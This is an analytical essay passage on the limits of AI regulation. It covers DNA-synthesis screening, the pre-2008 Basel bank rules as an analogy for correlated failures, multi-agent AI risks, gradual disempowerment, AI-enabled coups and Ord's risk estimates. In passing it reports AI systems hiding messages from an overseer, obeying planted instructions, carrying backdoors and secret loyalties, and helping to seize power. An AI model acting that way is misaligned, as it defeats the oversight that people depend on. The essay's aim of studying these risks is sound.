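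The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-sciences money will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. Laboratory machines that print DNA must not run a job unless an approved screening system has authorised it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

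Privately funded laboratories and individuals are exempt. A cult with its own money could buy from a supplier that serves only private customers and doesn't screen. A new American policy on high-risk pathogen research, announced in July, also works mainly through government grants. Two bills in Congress would go further on synthetic DNA. The Senate version would have the Commerce Department require gene-synthesis companies to screen, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

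An American law would still leave out foreign suppliers. China has about 34% of the world's DNA-synthesis providers, and an attacker needs only one that doesn't screen orders. ChinaTalk would put screening on the agenda of the US–China talks because it is narrow, fairly easy to verify and costs AI developers almost nothing. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that the United States could give foreign companies a reason to adopt the same standard, without a treaty, by letting only suppliers that screen sell there. The Montreal Protocol's trade rule worked in a similar way, though a supplier with no American customers could ignore the American rule.

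AI also makes screening harder, because most systems look for resemblance to known threats and AI can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that some redesigned sequences got past the suppliers' software. The study did not show that the proteins would have been dangerous, and the companies had issued fixes before it appeared. Such fixes will need continued funding as the design tools improve. A state that makes its own DNA can avoid screening altogether.

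### How much of the danger does AI add?

AI arguably speeds up a danger that would exist without it. Even if a global regime completely removed AI's contribution, a government could still secretly develop biological weapons, as the Soviet Union did, a trained insider could mail anthrax, and a laboratory could have an accident. Governments would still need inspectors to enforce the ban on biological weapons, and almost none of the proposals for AI regimes would provide them.

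The other reading starts from how rarely people have tried to kill on a huge scale with disease. Most biologists with the ability to do it don't want to, and groups such as Aum tried but lacked the ability. An AI adviser that gave such groups expert skill would create most of the danger from them, so removing the adviser would matter more than any other measure. Nielsen worries that superintelligence may "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

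The two readings disagree about how much of the danger comes from AI, and the novice trial allows a rough estimate. If AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success by *r* and the number of attempts stays the same, AI accounts for 1 − 1/*r* of the danger from such attackers. The trial's central estimate of 1.4 gives a little under 30%, and the top of its range, 2.62, would give about 62%. AI accounts for more than half only if it more than doubles the chance of success.

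These figures could easily be too low. The trial measured help with typical laboratory tasks, but an attack involves several stages. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of four independent stages, it would nearly quadruple the overall chance and account for about three-quarters of the danger. Better models would raise that share, as would any increase in the number of people who thought an attempt worthwhile. For a state programme with its own experts, however, *r* is probably close to one currently.

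The second reading is more convincing for small groups, and increasingly so as models improve, but the first is right about states, accidents and skilled insiders. A superintelligence could change this by finding pathogens that even a state's experts would not have thought of. A halt would then remove much of the danger from states too, while licensing would do so only if it kept such systems away from weapons laboratories.

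A regime would also have to avoid slowing the people who develop defences against pathogens. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to speed up work on vaccines and medicines. A halt that allowed specialised medical models would preserve some of this work, but compute limits tend to miss those models.

Other defences, such as cleaner indoor air, work regardless of who made the pathogen or how. Nielsen repeats an observation, probably first made by the researcher Carl Shulman, that high-containment laboratory space costs very roughly $1,000 per square foot, close to the price of property in San Francisco. Rebuilding America's roughly 140 million homes to that standard, at 1,700 square feet each, would cost about $240 trillion, or roughly eight years of the country's output. Cleaning the air in schools,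 offices and trains would cost far less, and it would also reduce the spread of ordinary flu.

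## Bank regulation before 2008: safe parts in an unsafe whole

A regime can also miss a danger within the field it regulates. Before 2008, supervisors checked banks one at a time, and several banks met the international standard until they collapsed in the crisis. Bank regulation is perhaps the clearest large-scale example of Leveson's point that parts that are safe on their own can be dangerous together.

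### Rules for one bank at a time

A bank funds its loans and investments partly with borrowed money, including customers' deposits, and partly with its owners' money, called capital or equity. Losses fall on the owners first, so a bank with assets of 100 and equity of 10 can lose up to 10 before its lenders and depositors lose anything.

In 1988, a committee of central bankers and bank supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland, agreed that a bank's capital should be at least 8% of its assets, weighted by risk. Under this accord, now called Basel I, a loan to a company counted in full, a home mortgage counted half, and a loan to the government of a rich country didn't count at all. A bank that made only mortgage loans needed just $4 of capital for every $100 it lent. More than 100 countries wrote the accord into their own rules, though it was not a treaty.

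These categories were crude, since a loan to a shaky company needed no more capital than a loan to a sound one. The committee published Basel II in 2004 to match capital to risk more closely. It relied on credit ratings or, at sophisticated banks, the bank's own statistical models. A common measure in such models is "value at risk", the loss that a bank should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred. A 1996 amendment had already let banks use value at risk to set capital for the securities they traded.

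### The warning of 2001

While Basel II was still a draft, Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues warned in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001) that the rules could cause crashes that would not otherwise happen. They objected that the banks' models treated market risk like the weather, which forecasts don't affect. When a bank forecasts turbulent prices and sells shares in response, it makes prices more turbulent.

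In calm times it hardly matters that banks use similar models, because some buy while others sell. In a crisis, they want to sell the same things at once. Common rules also remove some likely buyers. Bolder institutions would normally buy when prices fall, but they can't if they have to meet the same risk limit as everyone else.

Daníelsson and colleagues drew their evidence from two past episodes and from simulations. In one episode, in October 1998, the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days as banks and hedge funds that had made the same bet all tried to get out of it. Capital rules didn't cause that fall, so it shows only that crowding is dangerous. In the simulations, risk limits did make crashes worse, but the simulated market was much simpler than a real one.

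They also pointed out that value at risk is a poor guide to disasters. A loss that occurs on one trading day in a hundred happens two or three times a year, while capital rules exist to prevent much rarer crises. Value at risk also doesn't show how large the losses could be on the worst days. Two banks can both report a value at risk of $1 million when one could lose at most $1.1 million and the other $100 million.

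### When every bank sells

A simple example, adapted from *Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2008), shows how prudent decisions can add up to a crash. A bank has assets of 100, debts of 90 and equity of 10, and its assets may not exceed ten times its equity. If asset prices fall by 2%, its assets are worth 98 and its debts are still 90, so its equity falls to 8. The bank is now allowed only 80 in assets, so it sells 18 and uses the money to repay debt.

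One bank can do this and become safer while hardly moving prices, but if every bank does it, few buyers are left. Suppose the sales push prices down by another 1%.

| | Assets | Debt | Equity | Must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Prices fall 2% | 98 | 90 | 8 | 18 |
| After the first sale | 80 | 72 | 8 | 0 |
| Prices fall another 1% | 79.2 | 72 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| After the second sale | 72 | 64.8 | 7.2 | 0 |

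A bank at this limit has to sell nine times what it has just lost. If selling assets worth 9 lowers the value of the banks' remaining assets by less than 1, each round of losses is smaller than the last and the spiral dies out. If it lowers their value by more than 1, each round is larger, and the selling continues until an outsider intervenes or the banks fail.

Thinner equity makes the spiral more severe. In late 2005, Lehman Brothers had assets of about 25 times its equity. If a bank with that ratio loses 2% of its assets, it has to sell almost half of the rest to restore the ratio. The same arithmetic inflates booms. If prices rise by 1%, the first bank's equity grows from 10 to 11, and it can borrow another 9 to buy more assets.

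In Adrian and Shin's version, the firm itself chooses the ratio. They found that American commercial banks tended to keep theirs constant, while investment banks borrowed more heavily in booms and cut back in slumps. That would make the investment banks' forced sales even larger than in the example. Capital rules therefore add to pressure that lenders and the banks' own risk managers already create, so abolishing the rules would not end the spirals.

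### How far this describes 2008

In March 2008, lenders stopped renewing their short-term loans to Bear Stearns, a Wall Street investment bank, and within days it had to sell itself to JPMorgan Chase with help from the Federal Reserve. Christopher Cox, the head of its regulator, wrote that month that Bear Stearns had held well above the capital that Basel II required, right up to the sale. In Britain, Northern Rock won permission in 2007 to use its own risk models under Basel II. It announced a higher dividend because it would need less capital, and two months later its depositors were queuing to withdraw their money.

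*The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crocket and colleagues, 2009) concluded that highly regulated institutions had been central to the crisis. It called the idea that safe banks are enough to make a safe system a "fallacy of composition". Two of its five authors, Charles Goodhart and Hyun Song Shin, had also signed the 2001 warning, so the report does not independently confirm it.

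The forced-sale example fits hedge funds and securities firms much better than commercial banks. Hedge funds and securities firms cut their holdings of securitised loans (bundles of mortgages and other debts) by roughly a trillion dollars. Commercial banks' holdings grew by several hundred billion, partly because the banks took back assets they had placed in separate companies. The heaviest selling therefore came from firms that the Basel rules covered loosely or not at all.

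Basel II had barely taken effect when the crisis began, and American commercial banks were still under Basel I. The crisis is therefore good evidence for the mechanism that Daníelsson and colleagues described, but it can't show that Basel II caused the crash. Many banks were also weak individually, with little equity and large holdings of mortgage securities whose top credit ratings turned out to be wrong. Better checks on each bank would have caught some of this weakness, but they would not have stopped healthy firms from selling at the same time.

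### The repairs and whether they helped

The committee's next accord, Basel III, requires banks to hold more and better capital, requires the largest banks to hold extra, and limits how far banks can depend on short-term loans. National authorities can also demand an additional buffer in a boom and release it in a slump, much as Brunnermeier and colleagues proposed. Suppose the bank in the example had to build its equity up to 12 during the boom. After the 2% fall, it would have assets of 98 and equity of 10. If the authorities then returned to the limit of ten times equity, the bank would not have to sell anything.

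Supervisors also began to run stress tests. In 2009, the Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American banks against the same imagined recession and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in new capital. Such tests still examine each bank largely on its own. The Bank of England went further in 2023 and 2024. It asked about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms how they would react to a sudden market shock, worked out what their combined reactions would do to markets, and asked them again. It found that some funds were counting on loans that their banks did not plan to make.

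The Basel Committee's *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms* (2022) found that banks had become more resilient, especially those the reforms affected most, and that market-based measures of risk to the whole system had improved. But the committee was judging its own rules, mostly on data up to 2019, when economies were calm. The pandemic could have been a harder test, but BIS's *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards* notes that governments supported the economy so heavily that it is difficult to tell what the reforms contributed.

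A harder test came in March 2023, when several American banks failed and UBS took over Credit Suisse. According to Investment Executive, regulators called it the most significant system-wide banking stress since the financial crisis. An official report quoted by Advisor.ca concluded that Basel III had helped prevent something worse. But days before the takeover, Swiss authorities had said that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements, much as Cox had said of Bear Stearns.

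Critics think the post-2008 reforms were too narrow. Schwarcz (2018), in *Systematic Regulation of Systemic Risk*, complained that the new rules were still "unduly entity-based" and largely ignored markets. The economist William White concluded that the reforms had not adequately reduced the likelihood or cost of future crises. Events in March 2020 support them. Investors rushed to sell even American government bonds, and the Federal Reserve bought about $1 trillion of them within weeks to steady the market. Banks are sturdier than in 2007, but a spiral of selling among other firms can still require a public rescue.

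### Many agents, few models

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, could crowd together in a similar way. Only a few companies can afford to train the best models, so agents working for thousands of firms may run on the same few models. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that such agents may share the same flaws and fail at the same time.

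Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested this with trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 imaginary market situations and looked at the part of each response that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. If these leftover parts were independent, they would cancel out across many models. If they are correlated, some of the variation remains however many models take part:

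Variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Here σ² is the variance for one model, ρ is the average correlation between models, and N is the number of models. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor (ρσ²) of 0.010. Averaging ten independent models would cut the variance to a tenth, but at the measured correlation, averaging ten or even a thousand models would cut it only to about half.

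The more capable two models were, the more their leftover behaviour tended to agree, whether or not the same company had made them. Buying from several suppliers might therefore protect less than it seems to. However, the evidence is weaker than the analysis's 21 pairs would suggest, because they came from only seven models.

In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated a market of 100 rounds in which an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Some traders were copies of one AI model and the rest traded at random. Prices became more accurate as the share of AI traders rose. Then the researchers showed every AI trader eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AIs, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only random traders. The most capable of the three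 models traded in the right direction 42% of the time.

The comments also included instructions to trade on the false estimate, so the experiment measured obedience to planted text as well as shared judgement. Three models and three runs per condition are too few to establish that markets become riskier as models improve. The experiment does show that the agents' similarity can help when the information is good and do great harm when it is bad.

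### Collusion and speed

Agents can also cause harm by cooperating when people want them to compete. Hammond and colleagues describe German petrol stations that began to use pricing algorithms around 2017. Margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations, which suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. The evidence is strong but not conclusive, because the researchers who studied the stations had to infer which ones used the software. Language models might also collude in secret. In an experiment with older models, GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary text and got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

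Speed makes any of these failures harder to stop. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading algorithms made the fall worse, though they didn't start it. A five-second halt in futures trading helped end it. In a harmless case from 2011, two Amazon sellers used software to price the same biology textbook. One program set its price slightly below the other seller's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first's, so each round of updates raised both prices by about a quarter. The price reached $24 million before anyone noticed.

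Malicious instructions can spread quickly too. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation of up to a million agents in which one doctored image made agents pass on harmful instructions. The number of steps needed to reach every agent grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, reaching a million would take about 20 steps.

### Would a regime notice?

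A regime that tested models one by one would probably miss most of these failures. Either textbook program would have looked sensible if tested alone, and so would each trader in an accurate market. Training models to do what their users want doesn't solve the problem either. Ross and colleagues imagine hospitals whose agents claim as much as the billing rules allow, and insurers whose agents reject as much as they can. In this scenario, costs and disputes grow even though every agent does its job.

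Most licensing proposals would have each model audited separately, and the AI Act also deals with one model at a time. A halt would prevent more capable agents, but people could still connect millions of existing ones. Common safety tests might make models more alike, as Daníelsson and colleagues feared common risk rules would do to banks. Nobody has yet shown that safety tests have this effect.

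System-wide testing would start with a register of which models run which services, so that inspectors could see where a single fault would spread. Inspectors could then give many models the same situations and measure how often the models fail in the same ones. This need not be expensive, since the correlation test by Ross and colleagues took 2,240 responses (seven models, 64 situations, five tries each).

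Testing how agents interact is harder. Rival developers would have to put their models into the same simulation, and Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to make this difficult, so governments might have to arrange it. The simulation also has to be realistic enough to be informative but simple enough to run. Inspectors would also have to contain the agents, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

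Researchers are starting to develop the methods. *Colosseum* (2026) deals with auditing agents for collusion. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulates an economy, a financial market and a social network, and traces extreme events in them to particular actions. It checks the result by deleting the three or ten most dangerous actions and measuring how far the risk falls. Inspectors could use a similar method after a real incident, if the firms involved had kept adequate records.

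Some failures will appear only once agents are in use, so regulators would also need to monitor agents and be able to interrupt them, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too fast. Hammond and colleagues suggest gradual releases, compulsory pauses and limits on how many agents may interact. Such rules would have to apply to the firms that use the agents, but most proposals for AI regimes focus on the companies that train the models.

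### Repairing the regime from within

Defenders of a global regime can reply that this is a design fault the regime itself can correct, since an international agreement need not limit inspectors to looking at one model at a time. Daníelsson and colleagues said they were not arguing against regulation as such, and Brunnermeier and colleagues asked for "better and different regulation". The committee that wrote Basel II later wrote Basel III, with more member countries but much of the same machinery.

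The reply is right about what a regime could do, but the banking record suggests that it might act late. Regulators were clearly warned in 2001, but they adopted Basel II in 2004 and changed course only after the 2008 crash. Brunnermeier and colleagues reckon that the crisis was closer to the hundredth banking crisis than the first. Economies recovered from the earlier ones, so regulators had many chances to learn. An AI regime might not get a second chance after a catastrophe, which is a reason to include system-wide tests from the start.

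A repaired regime would also have to cover more than the largest models. Banks moved assets into companies that the capital rules barely applied to, and AI developers could similarly build huge populations of agents from models below a compute threshold. Two of the three models in the market simulation were the small, cheap versions that their makers sell for high-volume work. The AI Act offers one way to deal with this, because the Commission can consider the number of users when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk.

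## Gradual loss of human influence when every AI obeys the rules

People could lose control of their societies without any failure that an inspector would recognise, if AI systems that pass every test and obey their owners take over the work that makes people matter to governments and companies. Jan Kulveit and five colleagues made this argument in January 2025 in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and later that year in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that the loss of influence could be permanent and might end in human extinction.

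### Why institutions serve people

People can make explicit demands on institutions, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them. A company needs workers, a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a religion or a style of music needs people to pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues think societies depend on this need more than most people realise.

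The American federal government, for example, gets about half its revenue from individual income tax and another third from payroll taxes, so it would soon run short of money if most people couldn't work. War can also make a government depend on its people. In 1918, after four years of needing millions of soldiers and munitions workers, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women over 30. Such reforms had other causes too, since New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without a war.

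If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at nearly all work, displaced workers would have few other jobs to move to, whereas earlier machines took over some tasks and left others to people. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. Governments would collect most of their revenue from AI companies and could replace officials and soldiers with AI. Strikes and mutinies would then no longer threaten those in power, and spending on schools would no longer pay for itself through a more productive workforce. Governments might still look after people out of principle or habit, but they would have lost a strong selfish reason to do so.

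*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future with states that live on oil, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are fairly well off. The comparison works better for citizens' political influence, though the evidence is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy, but a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found no sign that oil had made them less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so it may matter a great deal whether citizens have secure rights before the state stops needing them.

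Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas that ruined or killed the people who held them have tended to die out, partly because a society needed healthy, productive members to survive. If AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, and also did the work, ideas that harm people could spread without weakening the economy.

Each loss of influence makes the others worse. A company run mostly by AI can pay for lobbying, the government it lobbies can relax the rules that protect human jobs, and a public that gets its news from AI systems may come to see all this as normal. People might therefore be unable to use politics to regain influence over the economy, or culture to regain influence over politics.

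People can lose influence even while they get richer. Suppose people direct 95% of an economy's spending and AI systems direct 5%. If the human part grows by 2% a year and the AI part by 30%, people direct only about half the total after 12 years and about 5% after 24, even though the amount they direct has grown by 60% over those 24 years. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI systems can outbid people for land and energy, so that people struggle to get food and shelter.

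### What inspectors would see

A country could spend twenty years replacing its civil servants, journalists and middle managers with licensed models while fully complying with a global AI regime.

| Part of the regime | What inspectors check | What they would find |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Whether a model helps with weapons, deceives people or escapes control | Models that pass |
| Licences | Whether developers meet the safety standard | Developers that meet it |
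| Incident reports | Accidents, break-ins and other harmful events | Nothing to report, since dismissing staff is legal |
| Compute limits | The size of training runs | Runs within the limit |

Licences could speed up the loss of human influence, because a government will more readily let a model run its tax office if the model has passed an international audit. Tests for manipulation, which Europe's code of practice already requires, would detect a model that tricks people into depending on it, but not one that people rely on because they prefer it to a human adviser.

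*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many systems, with no single agent or event behind it. Much of its management therefore has to happen after release, in how societies use AI and whether those societies meet people's needs. That work belongs to finance ministries, employment offices and parliaments rather than AI safety institutes.

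A regime could do part of this work by measuring human influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, for example, the shares of income that go to human labour and to AI. Governments already publish some of the necessary statistics. But a regime also needs a limit to enforce, and nobody can say how low wages can fall, or how many officials can be AIs, before a country has broken the rules. Few governments would let foreign inspectors decide how they staff their own ministries.

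*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes making AI agents act through companies with human owners. It considers the objection that such companies might speed up disempowerment, and answers that the returns from automation have to flow somewhere and that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment will be political. One possible remedy is a token tax, a charge on AI use measured in tokens, the small pieces of text a language model processes. *Token Taxes* argues that governments should pass one before they lose their incentive to help citizens. The tax could pay for pensions and benefits as wages disappear, but it would also make the state depend on AI companies for income, as oil states depend on oil. A law that gave every citizen a fixed share of the revenue would reduce that danger if the government kept obeying it.

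### Would people let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique that its author describes as very rough notes, accepts that ordinary people could lose most of their power but doubts that everyone would. It argues that even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own the AI systems, and aligned AI could invest the profits for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it. And if AI produced nearly all culture, people with money would still decide which culture to pay for.

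The critic also argues that the leaders of the few countries and companies ahead in AI would have a strong selfish reason to stop before they lost their own power. They could ask a truthful AI adviser what would happen if they carried on, and they deal with one another often enough for promises to be worth keeping. The critic guesses that a world in which everyone loses power, despite aligned AI, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

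Defenders of the argument reply that legally owning something may give the owner little control over it. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. The example also supports the critic, because English kings lost this power in open conflict and noticed they were losing it, though noticing didn't save them. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded in 1649, and James II fled abroad in 1688.

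Ownership also depends on a state that protects it. A worker whose savings disappear can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments cannot. Many people own almost nothing, so the critic's reassurance applies mainly to the rich.

Truthful advice helps only people who want to hear it. To build the most convincing version of the threat, the critic imagined a world with about 20 frontier AI companies and hundreds of firms adapting their models. In this world, customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies spend less on making them honest. Careful studies show that the popular assistants give worse advice, but most people ignore the studies. The critic found this scenario more convincing than expected. It requires slightly misaligned AI, meaning AI that serves what people want today at the expense of what they would want if they thought harder.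 A regime that tested models only for catastrophic behaviour would pass such assistants.

Some people hope to solve the problem by giving everyone a personal AI representative to look after their interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* objects that this would favour wealthy people, who could afford more and faster representatives, and careless people, who could gain an advantage by letting theirs act without supervision. A commenter thinks this underestimates representatives, which could, for instance, help millions of ordinary people to organise, something that has always been difficult and expensive. But a government would probably still have to restrain the most reckless users.

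Much of the disagreement is about how strongly competition pushes companies to give up human control. Governments can restrain that kind of pressure, as they did when they banned child labour and limited working hours even though both measures raised costs. The cost of a similar rule for AI depends on whether keeping people in charge lowers a company's output once or slows its growth every year. A company that loses 5% of its output once stays 5% behind its rivals. If human control instead cuts its growth from 25% a year to 20%, a rival that started at the same size is more than twice as big after 20 years. The critic's optimism fits the first case better, but nobody yet knows which case is more realistic.

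Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects as a sociologist that in Kulveit and colleagues' account every feedback loop makes the problem worse while people look on passively. Disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI and won limits on its use. Jedlička thinks resistance to AI may be better organised than the earlier revolts because many of the threatened workers are highly skilled. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to develop along different paths, so he thinks a uniform worldwide decline in human influence is unlikely.

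Resistance doesn't always succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, partly because the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them. The writers won because the studios needed them, a dependence that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce. Jedlička thinks people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced could form hostile camps, and that fear of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. A regime concerned only with dangerous models would be poorly prepared for that conflict too.

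Voters' formal power is probably a better safeguard than the argument implies. Most pensioners in rich democracies don't work, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and every democracy so far has depended on its voters' work.

### Work and reliance on AI in 2026

If the argument is right, people will lose work they can't replace, and a growing share of income will go to the owners of AI. So far there is little evidence for either. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but did not find a similar loss across the workforce. Higher interest rates and a correction after the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the gap among young workers.

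In an earlier study, from 2025, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found even less effect. They linked large surveys of Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots, though many of the workers used them, had made no noticeable difference to pay or hours. Adoption is also far from complete. In the US Census Bureau's surveys, about 22% of American firms used AI in 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier.

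Some evidence suggests that people lose skills when they rely on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. The two groups of patients came from different periods, so something other than lost skill may have caused the drop. If the effect is real, it would make AI harder to give up, because the people who could replace it would be out of practice.

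None of this shows that governments have become less responsive to their citizens, which is the most important claim. It also doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, who describe AI much more capable than the AI most people use today. Young graduates' difficulty finding jobs is a reason to collect better data on work and income, but it is very weak evidence of a permanent loss of human control.

The critic takes some comfort in the slow pace, because if the change takes decades, people can study it as it happens and respond with better tools than they have now. This seems right about the early stages. But people would also need enough political power to act on what they learned, and if the argument is correct, they would be losing that power.

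### Seizing power with obedient AI

Power could also pass to a few people quickly and on purpose. *AI-enabled coups* observes that even dictators rely on other people, because they need personnel to use military force and civil servants to govern. These people can refuse orders, whereas obedient machines would carry them out. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

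In a report published by Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI that surpasses top human experts at the skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They describe three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to one person. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI that other people then use in the government or the army. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and gain an advantage that nobody could match. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try to seize power, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy.

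Alignment, in the narrow sense of doing what the owner wants, makes the first danger worse. A model that passed every test for rogue behaviour could still help its owner arrest members of parliament.

Tests and licences are better suited to dealing with secret loyalties. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when it was told the year was 2023 and code with hidden weaknesses when it was told the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a later exercise, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden aim. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings or its training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Inspectors would therefore need deep access to have much chance of finding a secret loyalty, and someone who planted one for real would try harder to hide it.

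Davidson and colleagues recommend such audits, and they want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse by their own staff. They also want developers to share frontier systems with several independent groups, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Some of these measures would fit easily into a licence. For example, a regulator could require military AI to refuse orders that plainly violate the constitution, and test whether it does.

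Sharing frontier systems conflicts with another aim of most regimes. Regulators want few people to have the most capable models, so that terrorists can't get pathogen designs from them, but they also want to prevent a coup by making sure no small group has sole access. A reasonable compromise would give courts, opposition parties and rival agencies access to supervised versions without releasing the weights to the public. Only national governments could arrange this, and a president planning to stay in power illegally would have the most reason to refuse.

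### The regime's own power

A regime that controls AI also gives power to whoever runs it. The MIRI draft would monitor chips, training runs and researchers, which is far less intrusive than Bostrom's system for watching everyone, since most people own no AI chips and do no AI research. But a government could use the list of data centres to shut down an opponent's computers, or the research ban to silence an inconvenient scientist. Among member countries, only the United States and China would hold vetoes.

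Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is far more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. Without a halt, a private company will probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps in partnership with government agencies. If the company managed to align it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Scher and colleagues also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They propose to limit abuse through multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them.

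The comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and someone can control it. If it is decades away, the inspectors' powers would create some risk of abuse and bring little immediate benefit. The proposed safeguards are also only a sketch, and they work least well in countries without independent courts. Multilateral control would keep the United States and China from using the regime against each other, but it would not stop either from misusing its part of the regime at home.

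The danger of abuse may be greatest when a halt ends. By then, chips would be in known places under official control, few people would be allowed to work on advanced AI, and the governments on the council would decide who could resume first. A group that wanted exclusive access to superintelligence would already have much of what it needed in place. Members could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance who will oversee the first project after the halt and who will share in its results, while none of them knows whether it will be in the lead.

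### Delay under a halt, approval under a licence

A halt would delay both the gradual and the sudden loss of power, because both depend on AI that outperforms people at most important work. Some influence would still be lost, since companies have barely begun to use the models they have and could keep replacing staff with them for years. But those models could not do many jobs, and armies would still need soldiers. People would therefore keep much of the bargaining power that comes from being needed, and could use it to secure rights and shares of income that would be much harder to win later.

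Licensing would still allow humans to lose influence gradually. Regulators would approve each new model that met the safety standard, even as these systems took on more of what people do now, and competition would encourage everyone to use them. Licence conditions could make a coup harder, but if a government no longer needed its citizens, those conditions could not give it a reason to care about them.

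A joint laboratory could make the outcome better or worse. Keeping the most capable AI in one place would make it easier to seize, but if several governments really shared control, no single leader could give it orders. Citizens would still need a say in what those governments did together, and the governments would have less need to listen to their citizens as the laboratory's systems replaced more human work.

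## What it is worth to remove one risk among several

A perfect AI regime would not remove the risks from nuclear arsenals, weapons laboratories and undiscovered technologies. It could still be worth having, just as a vaccine can be worth having even though patients can die of other diseases. A vaccine's value depends on how deadly the disease is and how long patients would live if they didn't catch it. Similarly, the value of an AI regime depends on how much of the total danger comes from AI and how long civilisation would last if AI were safe.

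### Ord's estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He guesses the chance that each danger will, in the next hundred years, cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

| Danger | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|
| AI whose aims don't match people's ("unaligned AI") | 1 in 10 |
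| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as permanent dictatorship or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |

If these dangers are independent, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each:

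0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999³ ≈ 0.82

The total risk is therefore about 18% per century, close to Ord's own figure of one in six. Without the risk from AI, it would be about 9%.

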